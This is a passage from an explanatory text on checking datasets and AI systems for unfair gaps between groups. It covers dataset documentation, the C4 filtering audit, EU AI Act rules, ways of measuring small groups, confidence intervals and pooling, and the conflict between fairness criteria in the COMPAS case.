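The best-known set of questions for documenting a dataset is *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018). It groups the questions under seven headings: motivation, composition, collection process, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) traces the idea to electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet. Some questions apply only to data about people. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists several of these, including whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, for example by gender or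 race, and whether its creators got the data directly from the people it describes or from a third party.

Gebru and colleagues recommend that creators read all the questions before collecting any data, because a team that expects to explain how it found its participants may decide to recruit them elsewhere. They do not intend the questions as a checklist.

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets in 2018. A data statement records which variety of a language the text is in, who wrote or spoke it, and who annotated it. The annotators matter because someone who doesn't know a dialect may label a friendly remark in it as an insult.

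Dataset documentation tends to leave out the information a reviewer would most need to find the faults described above. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined public datasets and found that their documentation was most complete on what the data is for and least complete on how people had collected and processed it. Often the documentation didn't cover collection and processing at all.

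### STANDING Together

Health researchers have gone further and agreed on what to ask about groups. STANDING Together (Standards for Data Diversity, Inclusivity and Generalisability), an international programme, developed its recommendations between December 2021 and November 2023 with contributions from more than 350 people from 58 countries. The process centred on a series of votes, with 194 people in the first online round and 71 in the third. No draft item drew enough opposition online to be removed, but 26 people then met for two days in Birmingham, dropped three items and added one.

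The programme produced 29 recommendations. Eighteen cover how creators should document a dataset, and 11 are for people who use one. Users are asked to consider "contextualised groups of interest", which are groups with known or suspected differences in health outcomes that are relevant to the system's purpose. For example, skin tone would matter for a system that examines photographs of moles, while accent would be more relevant for one that transcribes consultations.

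Alderman and colleagues also say that every dataset has limitations and that missing documentation is itself a limitation. A hospital that can't find out how a vendor's data handled older patients should therefore record that as a risk rather than assume there is no problem. The recommendations are voluntary, although a funder or regulator could require them. A large and varied group of people agreed on what to ask, but that is weaker evidence than a trial showing that asking these questions narrows the gaps between patient groups.

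### The C4 audit

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages that Google used to train its T5 language model. Its creators ran an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, through a series of filters. One filter removed every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, which was originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting those words. The finished corpus had 365 million pages.

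In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues recreated the corpus with and without the word filter and compared the two versions. They sorted a random sample of 100,000 discarded pages into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the discarded pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics.

Dodge and colleagues then examined whose text the filter had removed. Because the author of a web page is rarely known, they used a statistical model to assign each page to the variety of English it most resembled. The filter removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were also more likely to be removed than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample that the researchers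 read themselves, 22% of the discarded pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The filter therefore removed most of these pages correctly, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

The filter was only part of what was wrong with the corpus. African American English made up just 0.07% of the finished version. If the filter had removed 42% of pages in the dialect, then without the filter they would still have made up only about 0.11% of the corpus. Most of the scarcity must have come from what people publish on websites, from the other filters, or from the dialect model, which was trained on tweets and may not recognise the dialect as well in longer texts. C4 probably had two of the four faults, a filter that removed a group's writing and too little of that writing to begin with, and dropping the word list would have fixed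 only the first.

The corpus was also geographically lopsided. In a sample of 175,000 addresses, 51.3% of pages were on servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Many sites use data centres abroad, so a server's location is a crude guide to where an author lives, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

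C4 is now old, and the figures don't cover the filters developers use today. Comparing a corpus before and after each filter still works, as long as somebody keeps the discarded text.

### Can anyone review web-scale data?

Some questions about how a dataset was assembled can't be answered when it contains hundreds of millions of pages. A data statement should describe who wrote the text, for example, but Dodge and colleagues consider it both infeasible and ethically questionable to identify a web page's author, so they measured dialect instead.

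A reviewer can check a random sample instead of reading the whole dataset. A sample of 1,000 pages is enough to estimate a share of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points, whether the dataset has a million pages or a billion. Dodge and colleagues used software to count websites and assign dialects across the whole corpus, but they used samples to find server locations and the topics of discarded pages. People can also read samples that no software handles well. In another project they describe, 51 volunteers who spoke a total of 70 languages checked whether five multilingual web collections contained the languages they were supposed to.

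Sampling works worst for rare groups, where a group review needs it most. If 0.07% of pages are in some dialect, a sample of 1,000 will probably include one such page or none. The reviewer then needs a classifier to search the full corpus, but one that wrongly assigned just one page in 1,000 to the dialect would produce more false matches than real ones. Someone who speaks the dialect would need to read a sample of the matches before anyone relied on the total.

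The objection is right about authorship and partly right about small groups. But a developer should still say which sites the text came from and which filters it used, and check whose text the filters removed. This takes few resources compared with training a model, and the developer already has the data, which outsiders usually lack.

### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of the companies that build large general-purpose models, reported that training data was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the researchers made several criteria stricter in 2025 and scored some companies for the first time, as Stanford CRFM explains in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*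 (2025).

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the EU's AI Office could enforce it a year later. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five documents that looked like such a summary, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In one of the five, Microsoft answered a question about its use of public data by stating that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

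Enforcement seems to have produced many more summaries, but not very informative ones. The same research group, the AI Accountability Lab, counted 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August. Most earned about a C for transparency and between C and D for usefulness. Developers commonly named Common Crawl as a source without stating which version they had used, and no developer listed the specific websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. The lab's later running count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 summaries, and another 46 models apparently lacked one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+. The best grades went to smaller developers such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, so it is possible to fill in the template properly.

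The AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). California also has a disclosure law. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings under it from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and general.

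Even a perfect EU summary would be of limited use for finding gaps between groups. Its main purpose is to help people enforce rights such as copyright, and its questions about processing concern copyright opt-outs and illegal content. A developer could answer them all without revealing that a filter had removed two-fifths of the pages in some dialect. An employer that builds a hiring tool on one of these models therefore can't seriously review the model's training data. It can review the applications and hiring decisions it adds, and test the finished tool group by group.

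### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires more than a public summary for systems that make or support important decisions about people. Article 10 makes the developer of a "high-risk" system responsible for much of the dataset review described above. The Act defines high-risk systems using Annex III, which lists uses such as hiring, welfare and policing, and Annex I, which lists laws on products such as medical devices.

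The developer must have data-governance practices that cover the data's origin, collection, labelling, cleaning and gaps. It must look for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. It must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system.

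None of this applies yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. Its stated reasons include delays in writing the technical standards developers are supposed to follow and in setting up national authorities.

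The duty doesn't apply to a system that was already on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If Amsterdam had kept Smart Check and never substantially redesigned it, the city could probably have waited until then. The new regulation also changes when developers may process sensitive personal data to look for bias, which the section on choosing groups covers.

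The phrase "sufficiently representative" doesn't specify how closely a dataset must match the population. In the hospital example, a dataset that drew 4% of its records from a group making up 20% of patients would be hard to defend. But an exact match isn't always the right goal. If a group makes up 1% of patients, a proportional sample of 10,000 has only 100 of its members, perhaps ten of them with the disease. A developer would do better to collect far more records from that group than a proportional sample would include, then correct for the difference when calculating averages.

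### Faithful data from an unequal world

Some people hope that good enough data would make the other practices unnecessary. They argue that a model should be fair if its training data includes everyone in the right proportions and every record is correct.

Alderman and colleagues reject this, because even error-free measurement would record the inequalities of the society it measures. In an invented example, a clinic uses a model to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and double-books those slots. It has complete and accurate records for 1,000 patients in each of two groups. In both groups, people who live far away miss 30% of their appointments and people who live nearby miss 10%. The model learns this correctly, and the clinic double-books everyone who lives far away, which is half of group B but only a tenth of group A.

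The clinic double-books 350 of the 800 patients in group B who would have turned up, and 70 of the 880 in group A. So 44% of the reliable patients in group B risk a long wait or a rushed appointment, compared with 8% in group A. A dataset review would find none of the four faults, and collecting many more records would not change the result.

The model treats people alike in that two patients who live equally far away get the same prediction whatever their group. This is one reason why a gap need not be unfair. But representative data didn't prevent the gap, so the clinic would have to change something other than the data to narrow it. It could find a better predictor than distance, send reminders, pay for transport or stop double-booking.

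Representative data is still worth having. In the kidney example, the sex imbalance in the data was the cause, and biased records would have given the clinic a second source of error besides the distances. Clean data also makes the gap easier to interpret, because once a reviewer has ruled out missing people, bad labels and careless filters, the clinic has good reason to examine the bus service.

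## Choosing the groups and measuring small ones

After checking its data, an organisation has to decide which groups to compare. A test can reveal gaps only between groups that somebody thought to include, which is how Amsterdam overlooked full-time parents. But comparing more groups requires more personal data, and finer divisions leave fewer people in each group.

### Where the list of groups comes from

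Discrimination law provides the most obvious list of characteristics to test, such as race, sex, age, religion and disability. Testers often test only those they can easily get data on, usually race, national origin, gender and age, according to Bogen (2024), *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a guide from a US civil-liberties organisation. Regulators sometimes decide how finely to divide people. Colorado's insurance regulator has limited its test to Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and White customers, which puts Korean and Filipino customers in one group and leaves out Native Americans.

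A tester can also choose groups based on known failures. If a voice assistant mishears some accents, its developer should compare results across accents, whether or not the law mentions them. But somebody has to notice the failure first, and developers are more likely to hear from some customers than from others.

People affected by a system can name groups that its developers wouldn't think of and correct how groups are defined. Bogen notes that legal and administrative definitions of disability can be much narrower than the way people identify themselves. A test that relied on disability-benefit records could therefore miss many disabled people.

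Finally, an algorithm can search the system's results for sets of similar cases that it handles badly. This requires no list of groups, but somebody then has to work out what the cases in each set have in common.

### Equal by sex and equal by race

An audit that checks every characteristic separately can still miss a large gap. In an invented example, a hiring tool screens 1,000 qualified applicants from each of four groups and wrongly rejects some of them.

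| Wrongly rejected | Women | Men | Women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) | 300 (15%) |
| White | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) | 300 (15%) |
| Black and White | 300 (15%) | 300 (15%) | 600 (15%) |

A tool can wrongly reject Black women and White men twice as often as everyone else, even though an auditor finds no gap between women and men or between Black and White applicants. In Gender Shades, the separate results for gender and skin tone at least showed gaps that could prompt a closer look.

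An intersectional group is defined by two or more attributes together. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989 for patterns of discrimination against Black women that neither race nor gender explains alone.

In practice, combining characteristics quickly produces many small groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) divided 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes into 32 groups, using four racial or ethnic categories, four age bands and two genders. The sample had 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, but only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Eight of the 32 groups had fewer than ten people, and nearly half had fewer than 25.

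Auditors often drop small groups or merge them into an "other" category. The law sometimes permits this. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, which should cover intersectional groups, but Bogen points out that auditors may exclude any category with less than 2% of the data. In an audit of 5,000 applicants, this exemption could exclude a group of 99 people.

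### Groups that nobody named

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (October 2026), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tested whether an algorithm can find badly served groups without being given a list of them. They used 223,228 chest X-rays from a public collection with unusually detailed records about each image. They trained a model on 80% of the images to detect an enlarged heart, used 10% to find groups and kept the last 10% to measure the results.

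The researchers first ran each image through a general-purpose image model with no special medical training. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists. A clustering method then sorted the images into 15 groups using these numbers and the heart model's predictions, but not the correct diagnoses or any recorded facts about the patients. The researchers compared these groups with 17 ordinary groups based on records of sex, age, race, body mass index, other illnesses and how the image was taken.

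| | 17 groups from records | 15 groups from the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Images per group | 711 to 18,894 | 223 to 4,354 |
| Accuracy | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
| False negative rate | 40% to 61% | 2% to 90% |
| Groups whose accuracy differed significantly from that of all other images | 8 | 11 |

The algorithm found wider gaps, but the widest one is less alarming than it looks. The group with 61% accuracy consisted mainly of images that the model had classified as showing an enlarged heart, and about 61% of them did show one. The model's published error rates imply that about 60% of its positive results were right across the whole test set, so the group's low accuracy seems mostly to reflect how often a positive result is wrong. Some of the spread in error rates was bound to appear because the clustering method used the model's predictions.

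A more useful group contained many men with a high body mass index. The model missed about 90% of the enlarged hearts in this group, compared with 53% overall. The margin of error is ten percentage points either way, but even the lower end, about 80%, is far above the overall rate. The model's accuracy in this group was 89%, slightly better than overall, so a test of accuracy alone would not have raised concern. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such patients to a specialist instead of relying on the model.

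They also tested the method on faults they had planted. They added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to X-rays, mostly those of sick patients, so that a model would learn to use them as shortcuts. The algorithm separated all four combinations of marks. A conventional test given information about only one mark missed the larger gap caused by the other.

On the real images, the groups mostly reflected how the X-ray was taken, such as from the front or the side, though several had no clear explanation. When the researchers replaced the general image model with one trained on biomedical material, they found gaps of similar size but partly different groups. The search is therefore a poor substitute for testing by race or sex. The ordinary test had found false alarms for 11% of healthy Black patients and 6% of healthy patients overall, but only one ethnic category was significantly associated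 with any of the search's 15 groups. Bissoto and colleagues recommend using both kinds of test.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

Testing outcomes by race or disability requires knowing or estimating each person's race or disability. Each way of finding out introduces its own errors.

**Self-report.** Experts usually prefer to ask people which groups they belong to, because other methods are less likely to match how people see themselves. But many people don't answer voluntary questions, as DWP found with its equality survey. If people who distrust the organisation are both less likely to answer and more likely to get bad decisions, the test will understate the gap. The organisation may also change the answers. LinkedIn tells users it may put someone who writes "Korean" into a broader "East Asian" category.

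**Linked records.** An organisation can match its files to another dataset that already includes group information, as some US health plans do. The other dataset may be out of date or use different categories. People who have moved or changed their names are harder to match, so the test may miss them.

**Observation.** Someone can also label a person's group by how they look or sound. Bogen cites health-care research in which such labels disagreed with self-reports up to 66% of the time. Observation can still be the right measure for studying discrimination based on appearance. Airbnb used perceived race to study whether hosts accepted some guests less often, since hosts react to what they see.

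**Inference from name and address.** US lenders, health-care providers and government agencies often use a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial mix of people who share a surname and updates it using where the person lives:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 60% of people with some surname are White and 40% are Black, and that one in 10,000 White people lives in a particular area, compared with four in 10,000 Black people. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate of living in the area gives a ratio of 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 4, or 0.6 to 1.6, so a person with that surname in that area has a 73% chance of being Black. The formula assumes that, within each racial group, surname is unrelated to where someone lives.

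The tester then has to decide how to turn the probabilities into counts. In Bogen's example, a surname and postcode suggest a 73% chance of being White, 22% Black, 4% Asian or Pacific Islander and 1% Hispanic. Meta assigns people to a category if its probability exceeds 50%. For 100 people with this profile, that rule would count everyone as White, including about 22 who are Black. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau instead uses the probabilities directly, so each of the 100 adds 0.22 to the count of Black people.

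Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 10% of group A and 20% of group B. If 30% of the people labelled B really belong to A, and 10% of those labelled A really belong to B, the measured rates will be 11% and 17%. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to six. This assumes that mislabelled people get the same results as the rest of their true group. If they don't, inferring people's groups can also exaggerate a gap, and researchers have found both overstated and understated gaps. Bogen still considers the method informative about which group fares worse.

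A tester can compare areas instead of labelling individuals. Researchers at Twitter, for example, related results to the racial makeup of US counties. Such a test could show that a lender rejects more applicants in mostly Black postcodes, but not that it rejects more Black applicants.

**Purpose-built test sets.** A developer can recruit people who agree to provide their data and their group membership. Meta paid participants to appear in a dataset for testing image and audio systems. The labels should be good, but volunteers may differ from the people the system will be used on. A separate test set also can't be used to find out what happened to actual applicants.

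### Changing only a name, a description or a dialect

With language models, a tester can avoid the problem of missing demographic data by inventing the applicants. Labour economists developed the method to test human employers, sending out identical résumés under different names and counting the replies (*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026). A tester can do the same to a model, using names more common among White or Black Americans and looking for consistent differences across many pairs. The tester can also state the attribute outright, such as "a 60-year-old woman", or write the same message in two dialects.

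In the largest recent name test, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran 24,024 paired job applications through each of 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to the newest ones. They report that the direction of the bias reversed between older and newer generations. Only one model favoured White-coded names, and it also favoured male names. Models that favoured Black-coded names tended to favour female names as well. An employer therefore can't use an audit of an old model to predict which group a new one will disadvantage.

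*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study in which Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names in applications for jobs, loans and medical triage and found no reliable effect. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as the names did. This is plausible, since a model that rates two applicants both eight out of ten still has to put one of them first in a ranking.

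The same review cites Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts to compare different cues for the same group. The cues changed a model's answers in only partly overlapping ways, and both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. A name may also suggest class or age, and an explicit description may make a model more careful than a name would. The seemingly conflicting results may therefore be compatible. An employer should test the model with its own instructions and output format, and with more than one cue.

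An average can also hide the effect of a name. Suppose changing a name raises half the scores and lowers the other half, each by one point. The average gap is zero, but every applicant's score depends on their name. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found a similar pattern in nearly one million summaries based on 1,073 résumés for 232 job titles. The models used different evaluative language for the same candidate depending on the name, without consistently favouring one group. A tester can detect this by reporting how often results change as well as the average change, and by running the same name twice to see how much the results vary when the name stays the same.

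Removing names does not solve the problem. The pain-management paper cites research showing that models make covertly racist decisions based on dialect alone, and a test of nine open-weight models in which the prose of résumés still revealed demographic identity after identifying details were removed. Dialect is harder to test cleanly than names, because the writer has to change the grammar and vocabulary without changing the meaning or tone. A model can also pass name and dialect tests, or any other test that changes a single attribute, and still produce a gap among actual applicants.

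### Privacy law and the exception for bias testing

Privacy law can prevent an organisation from collecting the data it needs for a group test. Unless an exception applies, EU law prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so European organisations can more easily test for gaps between sexes or age groups.

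The AI Act originally included an exception for bias testing, but only for developers of high-risk systems. A city or an employer that used such a system could not rely on the exception. The European Union's 2026 revision extended it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to developers and deployers of other AI systems. The revision's stated reasons are that deployers can also cause bias and that harmful bias can occur in systems outside the high-risk category. According to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the revision entered into force on 27 July 2026. Developers can use the exception now to prepare for the high-risk rules, which take effect later.

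Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, says the processing is allowed only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must also limit reuse, keep the data secure and delete it once it has corrected the bias. Deletion protects people, but it could make it harder to check later whether a gap has reopened, and the organisation might have to collect the data again. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had asked for such limits in January 2026.

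The exception allows an organisation to process data but does not oblige anyone to provide it. National traditions also differ. France rejects racial categories on principle, which makes racial statistics hard to produce. In the United States, mortgage lenders must ask applicants for demographic details, but the law forbids collecting them for other consumer credit, where lenders usually have to infer them.

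### Objections from the people being classified

Some people refuse to give their details because governments and companies have used such data against their communities. A promise to use the data only for fairness offers little reassurance if the same organisation decides on their loan or benefit. A leak could also endanger someone whose sexual orientation is illegal where they live.

Another objection to inference is that it assigns people an identity without asking them. Bogen warns against guessing sexual orientation, gender identity or invisible disabilities. A guess misrepresents the person if it is wrong, and may expose something they had chosen to keep private if it is right.

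Others object to who controls the data. A contractor offered Māori speakers $45 an hour for recordings that would help an AI tool handle their language. Advocates of Māori data sovereignty saw such projects as a new form of colonisation and wanted to develop their own tools, or at least be full partners.

The main reply is that discrimination against these groups is much harder to prove without data. This is a good reason to collect some data, but it doesn't justify collecting it without people's trust. Microsoft's research suggests that trust is possible. Disabled people were willing to share data if it would really help disabled communities, and were most comfortable when disability organisations took part in collecting it.

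An organisation can also keep the data away from the staff who make decisions, or publish only totals. Some methods protect individuals by adding random noise to the totals, but this distorts the results more for small groups. Changing a count by five people makes little difference in a group of 5,000, but in a group of 50 it could turn a 10% error rate into 20% or zero.

### Five errors in fifty people

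Even with perfect labels, chance has a large effect on results for small groups. If a system makes five errors in a sample of 50 people, its measured error rate is 10%, but the true rate could easily be 5% or 20%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If testers repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain it.

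A common choice for small samples is the Wilson interval, which Bissoto and colleagues also used. For a measured rate *p* in a sample of *n* people, it runs from

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

to the same expression with a plus sign before the square root, where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The table shows the results for a measured error rate of 10%.

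| Errors | People | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 4.3% to 21.4% |
| 50 | 500 | 7.7% to 12.9% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 9.2% to 10.9% |

Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many people. Finding no errors among 50 people is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 7%.

A tester can calculate in advance how many people a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap between error rates of 10% and 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about 200 people in each group. To detect a gap between 10% and 15%, it needs nearly 700 in each. For a false negative rate, only people who should be flagged count towards these numbers. If one patient in ten has the disease, a tester needs about 2,000 patients from each group to find 200 sick people in each.

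Finding no significant gap in a small sample therefore means little. Herlihy and colleagues detected no differences in false negative rates between groups of diabetes patients, but concluded that they had too few patients to tell whether the rates were equal.

Results can also depend on whether the tester counts recordings or speakers. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed a test of five commercial speech-recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from only 105 people. One person's recordings tend to resemble each other. When the researchers treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender together had an effect beyond their separate effects. After averaging the results for each speaker, they still found the separate effects but no longer had enough evidence for the additional one.

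### False alarms when testing many groups

At the 5% significance level, a test shows a gap one time in 20 when none exists. An auditor who tests 32 groups will probably get at least one false alarm even if the system treats all of them equally. If the tests are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 32 tests, a gap counts as significant only if chance would produce one that large less than 0.16% of the time. This stricter threshold means the auditor will miss more real gaps. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a gap between error rates of 10% and 20%, the auditor would need about 400 people in each group instead of 200. An organisation that hoped to find nothing could exploit this by testing many tiny groups and correcting for all of them.

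A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an auditor reports. It suits exploratory tests, where a false alarm leads only to a follow-up check. An auditor can also search for gaps in one part of the data and confirm them in another. Bissoto and colleagues split the images this way so that their algorithm could not form a group that merely fit random errors in the test images.

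### Borrowing information from related groups

When a group has only six people, no correction can make its own results informative. But results from similar groups can help. Statisticians call this pooling, and its simplest form moves each group's measured rate towards the overall average:

estimate = *m* + [τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*)] × (*Z* − *m*)

Here *m* is the average rate, *Z* is the group's measured rate, *n* is the group's size, τ is the spread of true rates between groups, and σ² is the variance of a single person's result. Suppose the average error rate is 10%, and true rates typically differ from it by about five percentage points. If a system makes two errors in a group of six, the measured rate is 33%, but the estimate is only 13%. If it makes 200 errors in a group of 600, the measured rate is again 33%, but the estimate is 32%, because the larger group has enough data for the estimate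 to rely mostly on its measured rate.

Structured regression, the method that Herlihy and colleagues propose, also uses what the groups have in common. It would estimate the rate for Hispanic women over 80 partly from other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. It has five steps:

1. Calculate the measured rate *Z* for each group.
2. Describe each group by its race, age band and gender, with a separate marker for the exact combination. Other facts can be added, such as the average number of emergency visits.
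3. Fit a linear model that predicts the measured rates from these descriptions. The fit minimises Σ(*n*/σ²)(prediction − *Z*)² + λΣ|θ|, where θ stands for the coefficients, the weights the model gives to each description. Large groups count for more, and λ is a penalty on using the descriptions.
4. Choose λ by repeatedly fitting the model to nine-tenths of the data and checking it on the remaining tenth.
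5. Use the model's predictions as the estimated rates, and calculate intervals by refitting it to many resampled versions of the data.

When λ is zero, the markers for exact combinations reproduce the measured rates, and when λ is very large, every group gets the same average. The best value is usually in between.

To test the method, Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, so that they knew each group's true rate. They then drew 20 samples of 5,000 and estimated the rates from each. Structured regression's estimates were substantially closer to the true rates than the measured rates were, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Narrowing the intervals by 20% would otherwise take about 56% more people. Two simpler pooling methods were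 about as accurate but lacked a standard way to calculate intervals.

However, pooling makes unusual groups look more ordinary. In the invented hiring table, race and sex taken separately predict an error rate of 15% for everyone. Only the markers for exact combinations can show that Black women fare worse than Black men, and with few people the method may reduce those markers to zero. An auditor should therefore publish the raw counts next to the pooled estimates, and collect more data if a small group's raw rate looks bad.

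Another option is to generate artificial records for small groups. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023), van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues did this with a generative model trained on the real test data. In their experiments, this gave more accurate results for minority groups than the real test data alone. As they acknowledge, generated records add no new information. The method applies patterns from the whole dataset to the small group, so, like pooling, it is less reliable if that group is unusual. It also requires some real records with group labels, so it can't fully replace the sensitive data that the EU exception covers.

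### What practitioners said

Most of these methods require only ordinary software. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) found that the obstacles inside companies are often more basic. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, they interviewed and ran workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, who worked on products such as chatbots, text prediction and fraud detection.

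Many teams struggled to decide which groups to test because they had no regular contact with the people their systems affected, only with customers and users. They tended to rely on their own experience instead. One participant wanted the company to provide a list of groups, since the possible factors seemed almost infinite.

Participants set priorities by how severe the harm might be, but also by how easily they could get data or fix the problem, whether a failure might go viral and which markets mattered most to the business. One team had quickly improved its product for speakers of British English, although they were unlikely to be among the worst served. The fraud-detection team's measure of success came from its customer, the money-transfer company, rather than from the people whose payments the system might wrongly block.

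Company privacy rules also restricted access to demographic details, and several teams considered asking their own colleagues for data. One participant objected that this would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us". Teams lacked money and time for testing, while managers pressed them to release products quickly in new countries.

The study is from 2022 and covers only three companies, so it doesn't show how common these problems are now. The 2026 change to EU law may ease the legal obstacle, but it doesn't give teams a budget or contact with affected people. More recent evidence from medicine suggests that basic group information is still scarce. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with information on age groups.

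## When a gap counts as unfair

An organisation that has found a gap, and has enough data to rule out chance, still has to decide whether the gap is unfair. Three claims are easy to confuse: that the groups' rates differ, that the system causes the difference, and that the difference is wrong.

The invented clinic double-booked patients who lived far away, which burdened many more of the reliable patients in group B than in group A. Counting is enough to show that the rates differ. Whether the system causes the difference depends on what it is compared with. It causes the whole gap if the alternative is a clinic that never double-books, but it may cause none of it if the alternative is a clinic whose receptionists already double-book people from distant postcodes. Whether the gap is wrong is a moral and sometimes a legal question, and the answer depends on whether filling the clinic's empty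 slots justifies the burden on people who live far away.

A system can cause a difference that is acceptable, as when a screening programme refers more people from the group with more cancer. But an organisation may be wrong not to address a gap it did not cause.

### Equal selection, equal errors and equal predictive value

Most statistical criteria for fairness are versions of three ideas.

Equal selection rates mean the same share of every group gets the favourable result. This protects a group's access to jobs, loans or school places, even if the organisation's records make the group's members look less qualified. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this criterion suitable for hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting whether someone will reoffend. The four-fifths rule for US employers, covered in the next section, is based on the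 same idea.

Error rates are equal when every group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Equal false positive rates protect people who have done nothing to deserve a flag, such as honest benefit claimants, while equal false negative rates protect people who need one, such as patients with cancer.

Equal predictive value means that the share of flags that are correct, called the positive predictive value (PPV), is the same in every group. The criterion mainly protects whoever has to act on the flags. If 80% of flags are right for one group and 50% for another, a caseworker has a reason to take the second group's flags less seriously, and so to treat people with the same flag differently. Calibration extends the idea to every score. In every group, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk should turn out to be true cases.

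These criteria conflicted in the case of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as White people. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that its high-risk ratings were right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova reanalysed the data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were correct.

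### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose a share *p* of a group are true cases. The model catches 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate, so correct flags make up *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by 1 − *p*, the share of the group who are not true cases, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

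Chouldechova used this equation to prove that if two groups have the same predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
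| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |

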